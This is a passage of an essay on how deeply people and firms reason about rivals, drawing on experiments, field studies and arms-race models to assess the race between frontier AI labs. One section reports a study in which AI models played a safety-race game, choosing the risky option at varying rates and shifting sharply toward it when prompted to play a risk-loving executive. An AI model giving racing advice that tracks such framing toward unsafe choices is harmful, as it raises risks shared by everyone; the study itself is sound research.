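
Under the 10% cap, Unsafe is the dominant strategy, and two Unsafe players do slightly better than two Safe ones. Under the higher caps, the game is a stag hunt, because each player does best by matching the other and both prefer to be Safe together.

### What people did

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two predictions, publishing them before they collected the data. The first was that people would choose Safe more often under the 90% cap than under the 60% cap. But after the first round, players chose Unsafe 56% of the time under both. The experiment was too small to detect a slight difference, but a large one would probably have shown up.

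The second prediction was that people's attitudes to risk would affect how they raced. Before the race, each player picked one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 tokens to a coin flip between 2 and 70. Players who picked the riskier gambles were no more likely to choose Unsafe in the race.

The researchers added the 10% cap later, after seeing that people weren't behaving as their original model predicted. Players under this cap chose Unsafe 64% of the time. The difference from the other groups was statistically significant in a direct comparison, but not in regressions that adjusted for players' backgrounds. Those backgrounds differed between groups. For example, South Africans made up 69% of the players under the 10% cap but only 23% of those under the 60% cap.

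After finding no support for either prediction, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the choices of 338 players. The clearest was that players tended to copy their rival's last move. In a regression that also included race position and the player's own last move, the odds of choosing Unsafe were more than twice as high if the rival had just chosen it. Players who opened with Unsafe also tended to choose it more often later, though this link was weaker.

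It is less clear how much of this is a response to the rival's last move. In another of the paper's regressions, which lets each pair have its own general tendency to play Unsafe, the estimated effect of that move is less than half as large and narrowly misses statistical significance. Players were paired at random, so if two rivals ended up with similar habits, they probably influenced each other. But they may have been reacting to the whole course of the race rather than just the last move.

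The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this result was statistically significant only in the version that accounted for first-round choices. After a player's own Unsafe move, the estimated effect was the opposite, and players who were further ahead were more likely to choose Unsafe again.

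None of this shows how many steps ahead players were thinking. A player who follows a rival's last move may be retaliating, trying to keep up, or choosing the best reply to a rival they expect to repeat that move. A survey after the race asked players what they had expected of their competitor, but by then they knew what the competitor had done. Forecasts recorded before each move, like those Fehr and Tyran collected in their pricing experiment, would help distinguish these motives.

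### What each extra step of reasoning would do

The game is easier to analyze in a simpler form than the one people played. This version assumes that both players know the race will last exactly nine rounds under the 90% cap, and that each decides in advance how many rounds to play Unsafe. Each Unsafe round adds 10 percentage points to a winner's risk of a setback. It also adds 1.4 tokens to the player's own earnings and takes 0.4 from the rival's, whatever the rival does in that round, so it doesn't matter whether the two players' Unsafe rounds overlap.

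If a player chooses Unsafe *n* times and the rival does so *m* times, the player's average payoff is:

- **After winning:** (109 + 1.4*n* − 0.4*m*) × (1 − *n*/10)
- **After a tie:** (59 + 1.4*n* − 0.4*m*) × (1 − *n*/10)
- **After losing:** 9 + 1.4*n* − 0.4*m*

Against a rival who always plays Safe, a player who also stays Safe ties and gets a payoff of 59. Playing Unsafe for a single round wins the race by half a step. The player then has 110.4 tokens and a 10% chance of losing them, for an average of 99.4. A second Unsafe round would only add risk, lowering the average to 89.4.

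A level-1 player who pictures an unthinking rival as always Safe therefore chooses one Unsafe round. A level-2 player expects this and chooses two, and so on:

| Level | Unsafe rounds expected from the rival | Unsafe rounds chosen | Payoff the player expects | Payoff if both players are at this level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 99.4 | 54.0 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 89.1 | 48.8 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 78.7 | 43.4 |
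| 5 | 4 | 5 | 57.2 | 32.0 |
| 8 | 7 | 8 | 23.5 | 13.4 |
| 9 | 8 | 7 | 15.6 | 19.8 |

The escalation stops at eight Unsafe rounds. Against a rival who plays eight, a player needs nine to win, which yields only 11.8 on average because the risk of a setback is 90%. A tie yields 13.4, so the player does best to choose seven and lose on purpose, which yields 15.6. Eight is also the best reply to seven, so the players are in a Nash equilibrium when one chooses seven and the other eight. They get 15.6 and 23.5 respectively, although each would have got 59 if both had stayed Safe.

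Up to level 8, each extra step of reasoning makes this race more dangerous and leaves two players who reason equally far ahead worse off, because the level-0 players are cautious. If level-0 players instead flip a coin in every round, a level-1 player chooses Unsafe in six rounds, and players at higher levels alternate between seven and eight.

How deep people's reasoning appears to be also depends on the assumed starting point. Players in the experiment chose Unsafe 56% of the time under the 90% cap. Someone who starts by assuming that the rival always plays Safe needs five steps of reasoning to reach about that rate, while someone who flips a coin needs none.

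Level-k reasoning could explain why the 60% and 90% caps produced the same behavior. If players start from an always-Safe rival, those at levels 1 to 8 choose the same number of Unsafe rounds under both caps, because they only want to stay half a step ahead. But this prediction depends on letting players mix Safe and Unsafe rounds. If they had to choose Safe or Unsafe for every round, a level-1 player who thought the rival equally likely to do either would respond differently to the two caps. That player would choose Unsafe under the 60% cap, where Unsafe is worth 37.9 and Safe 32.2, and Safe under the 90% cap, where Unsafe is worth only 9.5. People who paid little attention to the cap would also have behaved alike in both groups, so the result is weak evidence for limited reasoning depth.

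In the simplified race, a player whose rival chooses eight rounds does better to choose seven and lose on purpose than to choose nine and try to win. Seven rounds are worth 15.6 and nine are worth 11.8, but only because the winner's setback doesn't affect the loser. If the setback also wiped out the loser's earnings, choosing seven would be worth about 3 and choosing nine would still be worth 11.8, so the player would try to win.

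### AI models in the same race

In August 2026, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, compared people with seven AI models in the same game (*Humans Are More Diverse*). Each model played against a copy of itself.

A model can make a legal move without having kept track of the race, and such a move affects every later round. Before interpreting any choices, Pham and colleagues therefore tested whether Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, could follow the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time and always found the right payoff for a single round. But it worked out the current state of the race from past moves only 37% of the time, updated that state correctly 22% of the time, and got 17% of the expected payoffs right.

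The same model's choices also depended on labels that should not have mattered. Pham and colleagues replaced the words "Safe" and "Unsafe" with the letters P and Q and set the race in several stories. The story affected the model's choices when P meant Safe but not when Q did.

The seven models compared with people did not take this test, so it gives no direct evidence of how well they followed the race. The larger ones would probably do much better on it than Qwen.

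In the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano was close to that at 54%, but its GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe only 17% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 did so 22% of the time and Claude Opus 5 did so 33% of the time. Three small Gemini models from Google chose Unsafe between 73% and 83% of the time.

The models also reacted to different things. Pham and colleagues trained a separate statistical model on each group's choices and measured how much each piece of information contributed to its predictions. The rival's last move accounted for 48% of the total contribution for people, 51% for Claude Sonnet 5 and only 4% for GPT-5-nano, whose choices had more to do with who was ahead. The cap hardly affected GPT-5-nano, while Gemini 3 Flash went from always choosing Unsafe under the 10% cap to choosing it 54% of the time under the 90% cap.

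People played in more varied ways than any one model. Pham and colleagues sorted the sequences of moves into 11 common patterns, and people used all of them. Three patterns covered 95% of GPT-5-nano's games, and two covered all of Claude Opus 5's. Some of this difference is unsurprising, because the comparison is between 340 different people and 60 runs of the same model. One person who played 60 races might be just as predictable.

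Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time under the 10% cap and almost never under the 90% cap. Its overall Unsafe rate of 33% implies that it also nearly always chose Safe under the 60% cap. Under each cap, it chose the action that gives the higher payoff if both players choose it. Two Safe players get 59 each under any cap, while two Unsafe players get 61.2 under the 10% cap, 27.2 under the 60% cap and 6.8 under the 90% cap. A level-1 player would instead have exploited a Safe rival with one Unsafe round. Opus 5 may have reasoned that its rival would choose as it did, which was a good guess because the rival was a copy of itself, or it may have used a simpler rule about risk. Two labs that took advice from the same model might reach a pause in this way, but only if both followed the advice.

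Instructions can override any such tendency. Pham and colleagues told some models to play an executive with one of six levels of appetite for risk. Moving from the lowest level to the highest raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. An AI adviser's advice on racing may therefore depend heavily on how a lab describes itself in the prompt.

### Who tries hardest in a patent race

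Economists have run experiments on races for decades, usually patent races, in which companies spend money to make a discovery first. Unlike in models of the AI race, players get ahead by spending more rather than by taking more risks, and nobody causes a disaster.

In *Racing with uncertainty* (2001), Daniel Zizzo tested a well-known theory in which the leader invests more than the follower, and the race turns into a monopoly as the gap widens. In his experiment, leaders invested more than followers only when the followers were far behind, and the races did not turn into monopolies. Tied players invested more as they neared the finish, as the theory predicts, but so did players in general.

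*Understanding Perpetual R&D Races* (Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo, 2008) studies races that continue indefinitely and offer several prizes. In theory, small changes to the rules decide whether the players keep competing or one takes a lasting lead. In the experiment, people responded far less to these changes than the theory predicts, and in most versions one player took a lasting lead. Players invested most when they were close together in the race.

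Breitmoser and colleagues attribute this mainly to noise, using a quantal response equilibrium, in which players sometimes make mistakes. A small change in the rules can switch a perfect player from one action to another, but it only slightly shifts the odds for one who makes mistakes. This account fitted the choices well without assuming that players had a special desire to beat each other. A forecaster who assumes that labs are fully strategic might therefore expect a small change in regulation to transform the AI race when its effect would be slight.

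In a newer experiment, Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, found behavior closer to theory. Players chose no, low or high effort in each period, and gained extra knowledge from each other if both made an effort. In equilibrium, tied players make a high effort, while a follower who is at least two points behind gives up, which allows the leader to ease off. In the experiment, tied players made the most effort on average, then leaders, then followers. Play also moved closer to equilibrium in the second half of each session, so some early errors seem to have come from inexperience.

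These followers reduced their effort, whereas players who fell behind in the AI race sometimes took more risks. The games' different rules can explain this. A company in a patent race pays for its effort even if it loses, so a follower with little chance of winning saves money by giving up. In Fernández Domingos and Han's game, a player earns more in every round by choosing Unsafe, and the risk from that choice disappears if the player loses. Real labs face some of both incentives. A lab that is behind must still pay for its computers, but it saves time and money immediately if it skips a safety test.

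### Paying too much to win

People reliably spend more than theory predicts in contests where each player's chance of winning equals their share of total spending. Sheremeta (2013) reviewed such experiments and found median overspending of 72%.

With two players and a prize of 100, each spends 25 in equilibrium. If both spend 72% more, or 43, each still wins half the time, but their average profit falls from 25 to 7. With four players, each spends 18.75 in equilibrium. If all four spend 72% more, or 32.25, each loses about 7 on average.

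Limited depth of reasoning can't explain most of this. If the rivals spend *y* in total, a player's best reply is √(100*y*) − *y*, which peaks at 25 when *y* is 25. A player who only wants to earn as much as possible on average would therefore never spend 43, whatever they believed about their rivals. In the four-player contest, wrong beliefs could raise a player's spending by up to a third, from 18.75 to 25.

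Sheremeta lists several other explanations, including a desire to win for its own sake and mistaken views of probability. If winning gave each of the two players as much pleasure as an extra 72 tokens, the equilibrium would be exactly 43. Researchers can test for this motive directly by letting people spend money to win a prize worth nothing.

Noise also raises spending. Someone who has 100 tokens and should spend 25 has more room to err upward than downward, and a player who chose at random would spend 50 on average. If noise is the cause, people with larger budgets should overspend by more, though each extra token should add less overspending than the last. *Overbidding And Heterogeneous Behavior In Contest Experiments*, a comment on Sheremeta's survey, found support for this pattern in the same data. It also found support for a different pattern, in which overspending eventually falls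 as budgets grow, so the test does not establish whether noise is the cause.

The reason a lab races matters for policy. If it races because it overestimates its rivals, it might slow down once outside evaluators showed it how fast those rivals were really going, but that information would give it no reason to slow down if its leaders simply want to be first. Gan inferred the strength of the contest for leadership from the speed of the AI race, so the estimate would have included leaders' desire to be first as part of the prize.

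### Entering a crowded market

Players can also misjudge a contest before it starts. In *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (1999), Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo had people decide whether to enter a market with room for only a few of them. Danková and Servátka repeated the experiment in *Gender Robustness of Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (2018).

Each player starts with $10 and learns how many entrants the market can hold. The highest-ranked entrants, up to that number, share $50. Any other entrants lose their $10, so five surplus entrants reduce the group's total profit to zero. Ranks are set by chance in some rounds and by a quiz or puzzle in others, which players complete after making all their decisions. Players also forecast how many people will enter and earn $1 for each correct forecast.

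Camerer and Lovallo found that more people entered when ranks depended on skill. The excess was largest among people who had volunteered for the experiment knowing that skill would matter. These players seemed to forget that the others had volunteered for the same reason. The forecasts suggested that people entered because they expected to beat their competitors, not because they expected few of them.

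This failure to think about rivals differs from the usual level-k mistake. As in cursed equilibrium, the players could predict what others would do and still miss what those choices revealed about the others' ability. A lab could likewise know exactly how many rivals are racing and still overlook that each entered because it, too, thinks it has the best researchers.

The evidence has since weakened. Danková and Servátka tested 59 men and 59 women in New Zealand, whereas most of the original sessions included only men, and they reproduced the main finding only in part. The group's average profit was $29.28 per round when skill didn't matter and $26.14 when it did, a drop equivalent to about one more surplus entrant every three rounds. People who had volunteered for a test of skill entered less often overall, although the men among them entered more.

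Overconfidence may not be the right explanation either. Grieco and Hogarth argue from their experiment that people are drawn to uncertain prospects in areas where they feel competent, even when they don't overrate themselves. An experiment by Moore and colleagues (2007) is harder to explain this way. Collins reports in *Overconfidence* that too many people entered industries that looked easy and too few entered ones that looked hard. They gave too little weight to their competitors, who would find the same industry just as easy or hard. A general love of winning would have drawn too many people into both kinds of industry.

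## Field studies of firms and markets

In the late 1990s, managers of new American telephone companies had to decide whether to enter markets, much like players in the market-entry experiments, but they were risking their investors' money rather than $10. Their decisions matter more but are harder to interpret, because outsiders cannot see exactly what a market was worth to a company or what its managers expected. Economists have to infer depth of reasoning from what the companies did, and then ask whether costs, information or ambition would explain the same behavior.

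### Who foresaw the competition

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened local telephone service to new companies. A company licensed by a state could enter any city there. Building a network took time (six to 18 months per market for one company), so managers often had to commit to a market before they knew who else would enter. On average, two of the 25 companies licensed to serve a mid-sized city had entered it by 1998. Some cities had no entrants, and one had 18.

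Goldfarb and Xiao (2010), in *Who thinks about the competition?*, studied the choices of 96 companies across 234 of these cities. Companies tended to enter cities with fewer competitors if their chief executives had long industry experience, a degree in economics or business, or a first degree from a very selective university.

Goldfarb and Xiao estimated companies' depth of reasoning using a cognitive hierarchy in which a level-0 company considers only whether a city would be profitable without competitors. Level-0 companies all enter an attractive city. Level-1 companies expect a crowd and stay out, while level-2 companies may enter because they expect some rivals to stay out. Companies at the lowest levels therefore make opposite choices about the same city, while companies that reason more deeply differ less. In the model, sharp disagreement about a city among similar companies is a sign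 of shallow reasoning.

The estimated average was 2.59 steps, well above the 1.5 typical of experiments. At that average, about 27% of companies would take fewer than two steps. An executive with five years in the industry had an expected depth 26% higher than one with a single year. Among executives with little experience, a degree in economics or business was associated with about 40% greater depth, but the difference was much smaller among veterans. Graduate degrees made no consistent difference. Attending a very selective university was associated with 7% greater depth, but this result is fragile, since Goldfarb and Xiao found no link with university quality in a 2008 version of the study.

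Two of Goldfarb and Xiao's results suggest that experienced managers had an advantage in choosing where to compete, rather than in judging demand or running a telephone company. Goldfarb and Xiao found no consistent sign that these managers preferred cities with a different population or income. Among companies that had entered a market, the executive's background also didn't predict survival once they accounted for the number of competitors there. But they concede that well-connected executives may have had inside information about their rivals' plans, which would look the same as foresight in these data. Public announcements would have been a poor substitute for such information, since many announced entries never happened and many actual entries had never been announced.

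A shakeout followed in 2001, when telecommunications shares crashed. The number of new companies operating in these cities fell from 98 in 2000 to 64 at the low point. In the 2002 data, the average estimated depth of reasoning was 4.35, which implies that only about 7% of companies took fewer than two steps. The executives' backgrounds no longer predicted depth well.

The rise from 2.59 to 4.35 may have occurred because managers learned, or because companies that misjudged their rivals left the market. But by 2002 a company could also see which cities its rivals were already serving, and in a model that assumes everyone chooses at once, that knowledge looks like foresight. The rise therefore probably overstates how much the reasoning improved.

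### Forgetting that rivals are investing too

Internet providers faced a decision closer to a technology race in the late 1990s, when faster 56K dial-up modems arrived in two incompatible standards. *Coordination vs. Differentiation in a Standards War* (Augereau, Greenstein and Rysman, 2004) found that providers were less likely to adopt a standard the more of their competitors adopted it, so adoption of the same standard was a strategic substitute.

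Avi Goldfarb and Botao Yang applied a cognitive hierarchy to these decisions in *Are All Managers Created Equal?* (2009). Their level-0 provider upgrades if the modems look profitable, without considering its competitors. According to Goldfarb and Xiao's summary, providers with higher estimated ability were more likely to be in business ten years later, and in simulations the technology would have spread more slowly if providers had been more strategic. This suggests that some providers upgraded because they hadn't allowed for their competitors upgrading too.

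Goldfarb and Yang's study is the best field evidence that shallow reasoning can speed up the adoption of a technology, but it is weaker than the telephone study. They had no data on the managers or the companies' characteristics, so they couldn't check whether the supposedly deeper reasoners had more training or experience. A provider that picked the less popular standard may also have seen its neighbors' choices and wanted to differ, which takes no prediction.

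The comparison with AI is also limited, because a provider that upgraded late could still buy the modems, and nobody's upgrade endangered anyone else. The commercial part carries over. A lab that estimates the demand for a better model but forgets that four others are training one for the same customers will spend too much on it.

Shipowners seem to have made this mistake repeatedly. *Waves in Ship Prices and Investment* (2015), by Robin Greenwood and Samuel Hanson, examines the market for dry bulk ships, which carry cargoes such as coal, ore and grain. When ships were earning a lot, owners paid high prices for used ones and ordered new ones. Their later returns were poor, partly because the new ships arrived together and competed for the same cargo.

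Greenwood and Hanson explain this with a model in which owners expect high demand to last longer than it does and partly neglect the ships their competitors are ordering. The estimates suggest that modest errors of this kind can cause very large swings in prices and investment. But the evidence comes from the behavior of the whole industry, so it doesn't show any particular owner's level of reasoning, and the two errors are hard to separate because both lead to too many ships. Owners might also have knowingly accepted lower returns in good times.

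A new ship takes years to arrive, so an owner who has misjudged the competition finds out long after ordering it. The same is true of a lab that commits to a data center.

### Bidding for electricity in Texas

Texas opened its wholesale electricity market in August 2001. Companies sold most of their power under contracts, and an hourly auction covered the difference between planned production and actual demand. This auction handled 2% to 5% of all power. Each company stated how much it would supply at each price, and every company the grid operator called on received the same price per unit.

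A company's best bid to sell power depends on how much more its rivals will supply when the price rises. The less they will add, the more it can charge without losing the sale.

In most markets, a high price could mean that a company has high costs or that it underestimates the competition. In *Does Strategic Ability Affect Efficiency?*, Hortaçsu, Luco and colleagues (2019) could tell these apart because they had data on each plant's efficiency and fuel costs. They compared actual bids with best replies in 99 weekday evening auctions between August 2002 and January 2003. By then the companies had been bidding every hour for a year.

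One large company bid very close to its best reply. Many small companies priced themselves out of the auction. One of them had nearly 400 megawatts of spare capacity but offered only 35, at high prices. Each company would have earned between $4.3 million and $37.4 million more a year by bidding its best reply than by staying out of the auction except to meet its contracts. Only Reliant, the largest bidder, captured more than half of this potential gain.

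Hortaçsu and colleagues fitted a cognitive hierarchy model to 12 companies with two thirds of the state's generating capacity. A level-0 company uses the auction only to meet its contracts, however high the price. A level-1 company thinks all its rivals do this, so it expects little competition and asks for high prices. Companies at higher levels expect more competition, so they offer more power at lower prices. The smallest company, about a ninth the size of the largest, had roughly a 50% chance of being at level 0, a 35% chance of being at level 1 and a 10% chance of being at level 2. The largest companies bid much as an equilibrium model would predict.

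Size probably mattered because large companies could afford specialists. When Hortaçsu and colleagues visited some of the companies in 2004, the large ones had trading floors, several employees with doctorates and their own software for calculating bids. At the small ones, the bidders tended to be experts on the plant and had less time for the auction. Controlling for whether a company's traders had a degree in economics, business or finance reduced the estimated effect of size by almost 80%. This evidence is limited, because it comes from only 12 companies and the researchers sometimes had to guess from LinkedIn profiles who had been in charge. Good bidding probably did not make the largest companies large, because the two biggest had been utilities before the market opened.

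#### What else could explain the bids

Collusion is an unlikely explanation, because many small companies sold nothing in the auction and the large ones would have had to pay them to stay out. Technical limits are not a good explanation either, because large companies could not change their output more quickly than small ones, and companies asked for too much even where congested power lines would not have protected them from competition.

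In October 2002, a nuclear generator went offline for about two months, removing 2,300 megawatts of capacity. The remaining companies faced weaker competition, so a company that was thinking about its rivals should have asked for higher prices. The three largest companies did, but the three smallest did not, although they adjusted their bids when their own costs changed. This is much better evidence of limited reasoning about rivals than low profits would be, because it shows which kind of news the small companies did not respond to.

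This doesn't show that the companies were unable to reason further. Hortaçsu and colleagues chose their level-0 rule partly because it resembled the bids they had seen, a practice that critics of level-k models object to. They did test the model on data it had not been fitted to. When they left the outage months out of the estimation, its predictions explained 56% of the variation in profits during the outage, compared with 25% for a model in which every company gives a best reply to its rivals' actual bids. But the same model would fit a small company whose managers understood the auction and had decided it wasn't worth their time. Hortaçsu and colleagues treat the levels as a description of how companies were managed, not as literal steps of reasoning.

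A company also didn't need many steps of reasoning to do well. The grid operator published everyone's combined bids two days after each auction. Every company except the largest would have earned more by choosing its best response to the bids from three days earlier. Labs have no such record of their rivals' willingness to pause.

#### Who paid for the mistakes

When small companies priced cheap plants out of the auction, more expensive plants ran instead. Hortaçsu and colleagues estimated that production costs would fall by 7% in hours that needed extra power if the six smallest companies bid with the sophistication of the median company. Costs would still fall by 6.2% if rivals never noticed the improvement, so nearly all of the benefit would come from the small companies' own bids.

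Better reasoning gained through a merger did not always lower costs. Costs would fall by 2.6% if the largest company took over the smallest one's bidding, but they would rise by 18% if the two largest companies combined, because the merged company would have more power to raise prices. In this auction, a sophisticated company helps to lower costs as long as it still has competitors.

### Asking the managers

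All these studies infer beliefs from behavior. *Reasoning About Competitive Reactions* takes a more direct approach and looks for signs that executives try to predict how competitors will respond to them. Three exploratory studies found that managers thought about what competitors had done and might do next, but seldom about how competitors would react to a move of their own. Such a manager could forecast a rival's next product quite well and still be surprised by a price war.

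Olivier Coibion, Yuriy Gorodnichenko and colleagues surveyed managers in New Zealand for *Do You Know That I Know That You Know…?* (2021). They asked managers what they expected to happen in the economy and what they thought other managers expected, then gave some of them new information to see how both answers changed. A standard model, in which people have imperfect information but reason without limit about one another, did not match all the results. Adding level-k thinking did not fix this, but allowing managers to start with different views about the long run did.

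This result is a reason to be cautious about attributing misjudgments to how many steps ahead people reason. The managers surveyed were forecasting the economy, not competing with one another, so they had little reason to think hard about what others believed. Still, the finding suggests another way labs could misread each other. An executive who thinks advanced AI is very dangerous and one who thinks the danger is exaggerated could both reason many steps ahead and still mispredict each other, because they start from different beliefs about the world.

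### Learning from feedback

*Testing Game Theory in the Field* (2011), by Robert Östling, Joseph Tao-yi Wang and colleagues, analyzed seven weeks of a daily Swedish lottery with about 54,000 entries per game. Players chose a whole number from 1 to 99,999, and the lowest number that nobody else had chosen won. A low number was good only if others avoided it, so players had to predict each other's choices. Because the game was repeated daily, they had a chance to learn from earlier rounds.

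At first, players chose very low numbers more often than in equilibrium, and numbers in the low thousands less often. A cognitive hierarchy model can explain some of these early departures. Over the seven weeks, choices moved surprisingly close to the equilibrium, which is hard to calculate even for someone who knows the theory.

A crowd can approach an equilibrium by adjusting to results, as Nagel's students did, so the players need not have started reasoning more deeply. Anyone could see the winning numbers and choose something similar the next day. The regular players may also have differed from those who tried the game once.

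Frequent results don't guarantee learning, though. In Texas, companies offered about as much capacity in the market's second year as in its first, and Hortaçsu and colleagues found a negligible change in estimated depth of reasoning over their six months of data. *Understanding Strategic Bidding in Restructured Electricity Markets*, an earlier paper by Hortaçsu and Puller, reported that smaller companies did move closer to the best bids over time. Even if they did, a large gap remained after thousands of auctions with prompt data on rivals' bids. A company that never offers its power doesn't see the sales it missed, so its results look normal and its managers have no reason to reconsider.

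A lab that never offers to pause would be in the same position, because it would keep seeing its rivals race and never find out whether they would have accepted an offer.

### What this suggests about frontier labs

Frontier labs look more like Reliant than like the small Texas companies. They have a lot at stake and can hire whoever they like, so it is reasonable to treat them as nearly fully strategic in decisions they make often, such as prices and release dates. But Reliant's advantage came from people whose daily job was to study that auction. A lab may have excellent analysts of its competitors' products but nobody whose job is to work out how those competitors would respond to a slowdown.

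Experience counts for less. The telephone executives averaged almost 18 years in their industry, and many of them still crowded into the same cities when the rules changed. Nobody has run a frontier lab for that long. Education is also a mixed case. In the telephone study, executives with degrees in economics or business had higher estimated depth than those with degrees in engineering or science, and several lab leaders, including Amodei and Hassabis, are scientists by training. I would not put much weight on this, because the labs can employ as many economists as they want.

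Ownership may matter more than experience. Goldfarb and Xiao estimated that managers at subsidiaries of larger telecommunications companies reasoned fewer steps ahead than other managers, despite having more experience. They think the most likely reason is that parent companies rewarded growth and could cover losses. Google DeepMind also has a rich parent, and Meta can fund its AI research from advertising revenue. If such a lab expands without much regard for its rivals, its managers may have thought carefully about those rivals and concluded that they had little to lose from a mistake.

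Labs' greatest disadvantage is poor feedback. They get regular practice responding to rivals' releases, but it takes them years to learn whether their investments in computing were right. In a joint pause, labs would have to make large commitments while only guessing who else would join, much as telephone companies did when choosing which cities to enter in 1998.

### How long markets take to remove weak players

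Economists' standard reply to such evidence is that companies that misjudge their rivals lose money and eventually fail, so the survivors behave as if they were fully strategic, whether or not anyone in them reasons that way. The telephone industry offers limited support for this. Companies with higher estimated depth in 1998 were more likely to survive until 2002, and the survivors among them had higher revenues. However, Goldfarb and Xiao calculated depth from traits such as experience and the age of the company, which could help a company survive for other reasons. The result did hold when they controlled for the company's age and size.

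Even there, selection took years and needed a stock market crash. Only 42% of the companies licensed in 1998 were still operating independently in the industry four years later, though some of the others had been bought or had moved into other businesses. Two thirds survived if only clear failures count as exits. In the 2008 version of the study, Goldfarb and Xiao found that measured ability had risen substantially only by 2004.

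Elsewhere the process was slower. Only one of the Texas companies that Hortaçsu and colleagues analyzed had been sold by 2005, about four years after the market opened, even though most had been giving up millions of dollars a year. The auction was a small part of their business, and profits from long-term contracts could cover the loss. The survival gap among internet providers was measured over ten years. In shipping, booms and busts recurred for decades, more than long enough for careless owners to go bankrupt.

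Gan's worked example, borrowed from the AI Futures Project, allows 18 months for the most dangerous part of the AI race. If that is anywhere near right, the labs in the race will mostly be the same at the end of this period as at the start, and they will keep the habits of reasoning they already have. With longer timelines, selection would be more likely to change which labs remain.

More time would help only if markets punished the mistakes that increase danger. A telephone company that overlooked its rivals lost its own money. But a lab that overestimates its rivals' speed and cuts safety work to keep up may win customers from more careful labs while adding to a danger that everyone shares. The more careful labs would then be under pressure to change.

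## Evidence on political leaders and past arms races

Governments rarely collapse when they misjudge a rival, so we can't rely on market competition to remove the ones that reason badly. Political leaders might still reason further ahead than most people, because their work gives them practice or because poor strategists don't reach high office.

### Experienced policymakers in experiments

Hafner-Burton, LeVeck and colleagues (2014), in *Decision Maker Preferences for International Legal Cooperation*, recruited 92 American policy elites with an average of 21 years of experience, including former members of Congress, trade negotiators, civil servants and senior executives. They compared them with 509 students at the University of California, San Diego. Both groups played six guessing games with multipliers from 1/4 to 7/4. Players counted as level 1 or level 2 if at least four of their six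 guesses matched that level. Level 2 also included anyone who reasoned further, and everyone else was level 0.

Most of the elites were at level 1. In *The role of self-interest in elite bargaining* (LeVeck, Hughes and colleagues, 2014), the share of elites at level 0 was 29 percentage points lower than the share of students, while the shares at level 1 and level 2 were about 20 and 9 points higher. Elites were also more patient, choosing more often to wait an extra month for a larger prize.

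Some of the gap in levels between elites and students may be due to whom they were playing, since elites knew their opponents were other elites and students knew theirs were other students.

Hafner-Burton and colleagues also asked participants how likely they would be to join a trade agreement. Students at level 2 were 11 percentage points more likely to join than those at level 0. Adding a mechanism to punish violators raised the likelihood by only 5 points. The effect of reasoning depth looked similar among elites, although with a sample of 92 the study could have missed a moderate difference. Level-2 players more often commented that their own decision might lead other countries to join.

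That fits the stag hunt in which one lab can safely pause first because it knows the other will follow. But the question described a treaty that was worth more if others joined and complied, which makes joining a strategic complement. Hafner-Burton and colleagues warn that deeper reasoners may be less cooperative in other settings. The treaty was also hypothetical, and the researchers recruited the elites through professional contacts. When they sent the same invitation to congressional staff who didn't know them, nobody replied.

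They advise people who model international relations to check whether a result still holds if leaders are level-1 players, especially when the situation is rare and leaders can't learn from repetition. An agreement to pause AI development would be such a situation.

#### Refusing a bad deal

LeVeck and colleagues had 102 elites and 132 students bargain over a $100 lottery prize. One player offered a share and the other stated the lowest share they would accept. If the offer was below that minimum, neither got anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept a dollar. Students demanded $25 on average and elites demanded $31. Elites also offered more than students, $43 compared with $39.

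Within each group, people who reasoned further or were more patient demanded less, so deeper reasoning doesn't explain the higher demands. Among elites, demands rose with experience. Age doesn't seem to be the reason, since demands did not rise with age in a separate sample of online workers. Experience may teach negotiators to hold out for more, or people who hold out may have longer careers.

A government with such preferences could reject a slowdown that locks in its rival's lead, even if it expected to do worse in a race. Changing how many steps ahead a model's players reason would not capture this, because the payoffs would be wrong. The elites who offered $43 seem to have understood their opponents quite well.

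These two papers are a single body of evidence about depth of reasoning, because they appear to share 509 students and probably most of their elites. According to LeVeck and colleagues' supplementary appendix, 95 of the elites completed the reasoning and patience tasks.

#### How different elites are

The political scientist Joshua Kertzer reviewed experiments on both political elites and ordinary people. After a correction for multiple testing, only 19 of 162 comparisons showed a significant difference between the two groups' responses. In his abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are the elites worse than you think?* (2020), Kertzer attributes many gaps in political attitudes to the makeup of the elite rather than to its expertise.

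Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, confirmed the count but doubted what it means. Of the 139 treatments they judged relevant, only 28 had a significant effect on the public and 30 on elites, and two groups will look alike if neither responds to a treatment. In 19 of the 30 cases where elites did respond, their response differed significantly from the public's, though selecting cases with clear elite effects tends to exaggerate the gap. Kertzer's review is therefore a reason not to assume that leaders are fundamentally different from other people, but it can't show how many steps ahead they think.

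### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker, began to write down equations for the causes of war while serving in an ambulance unit in the First World War. His model of an arms race describes how two countries' levels of arms, *x* and *y*, change over time:

d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

Each country adds arms in response to its rival's (*k* and *l*), cuts back because of the burden of its own (*a* and *b*), and has a constant grievance that doesn't depend on either country's arms (*g* and *h*). Suppose two identical countries start with 50 units each and adjust once a year, with *a* and *b* at 0.5. In one race they react mildly to each other, with *k* and *l* at 0.3 and grievances of 20. In the other they react strongly, with *k* and *l* at 0.6 and grievances of 5.

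| Year | Mild reactions | Strong reactions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 60 | 60 |
| 2 | 68 | 71 |
| 5 | 84 | 111 |
| 10 | 95 | 209 |
| 20 | 99 | 623 |

The mild race levels off at 100, while the strong one keeps accelerating, even though its grievances are smaller and both races look the same in the first year. Arms levels stabilise only if *ab* is greater than *kl*, meaning that the burden of arms outweighs the reaction to the rival.

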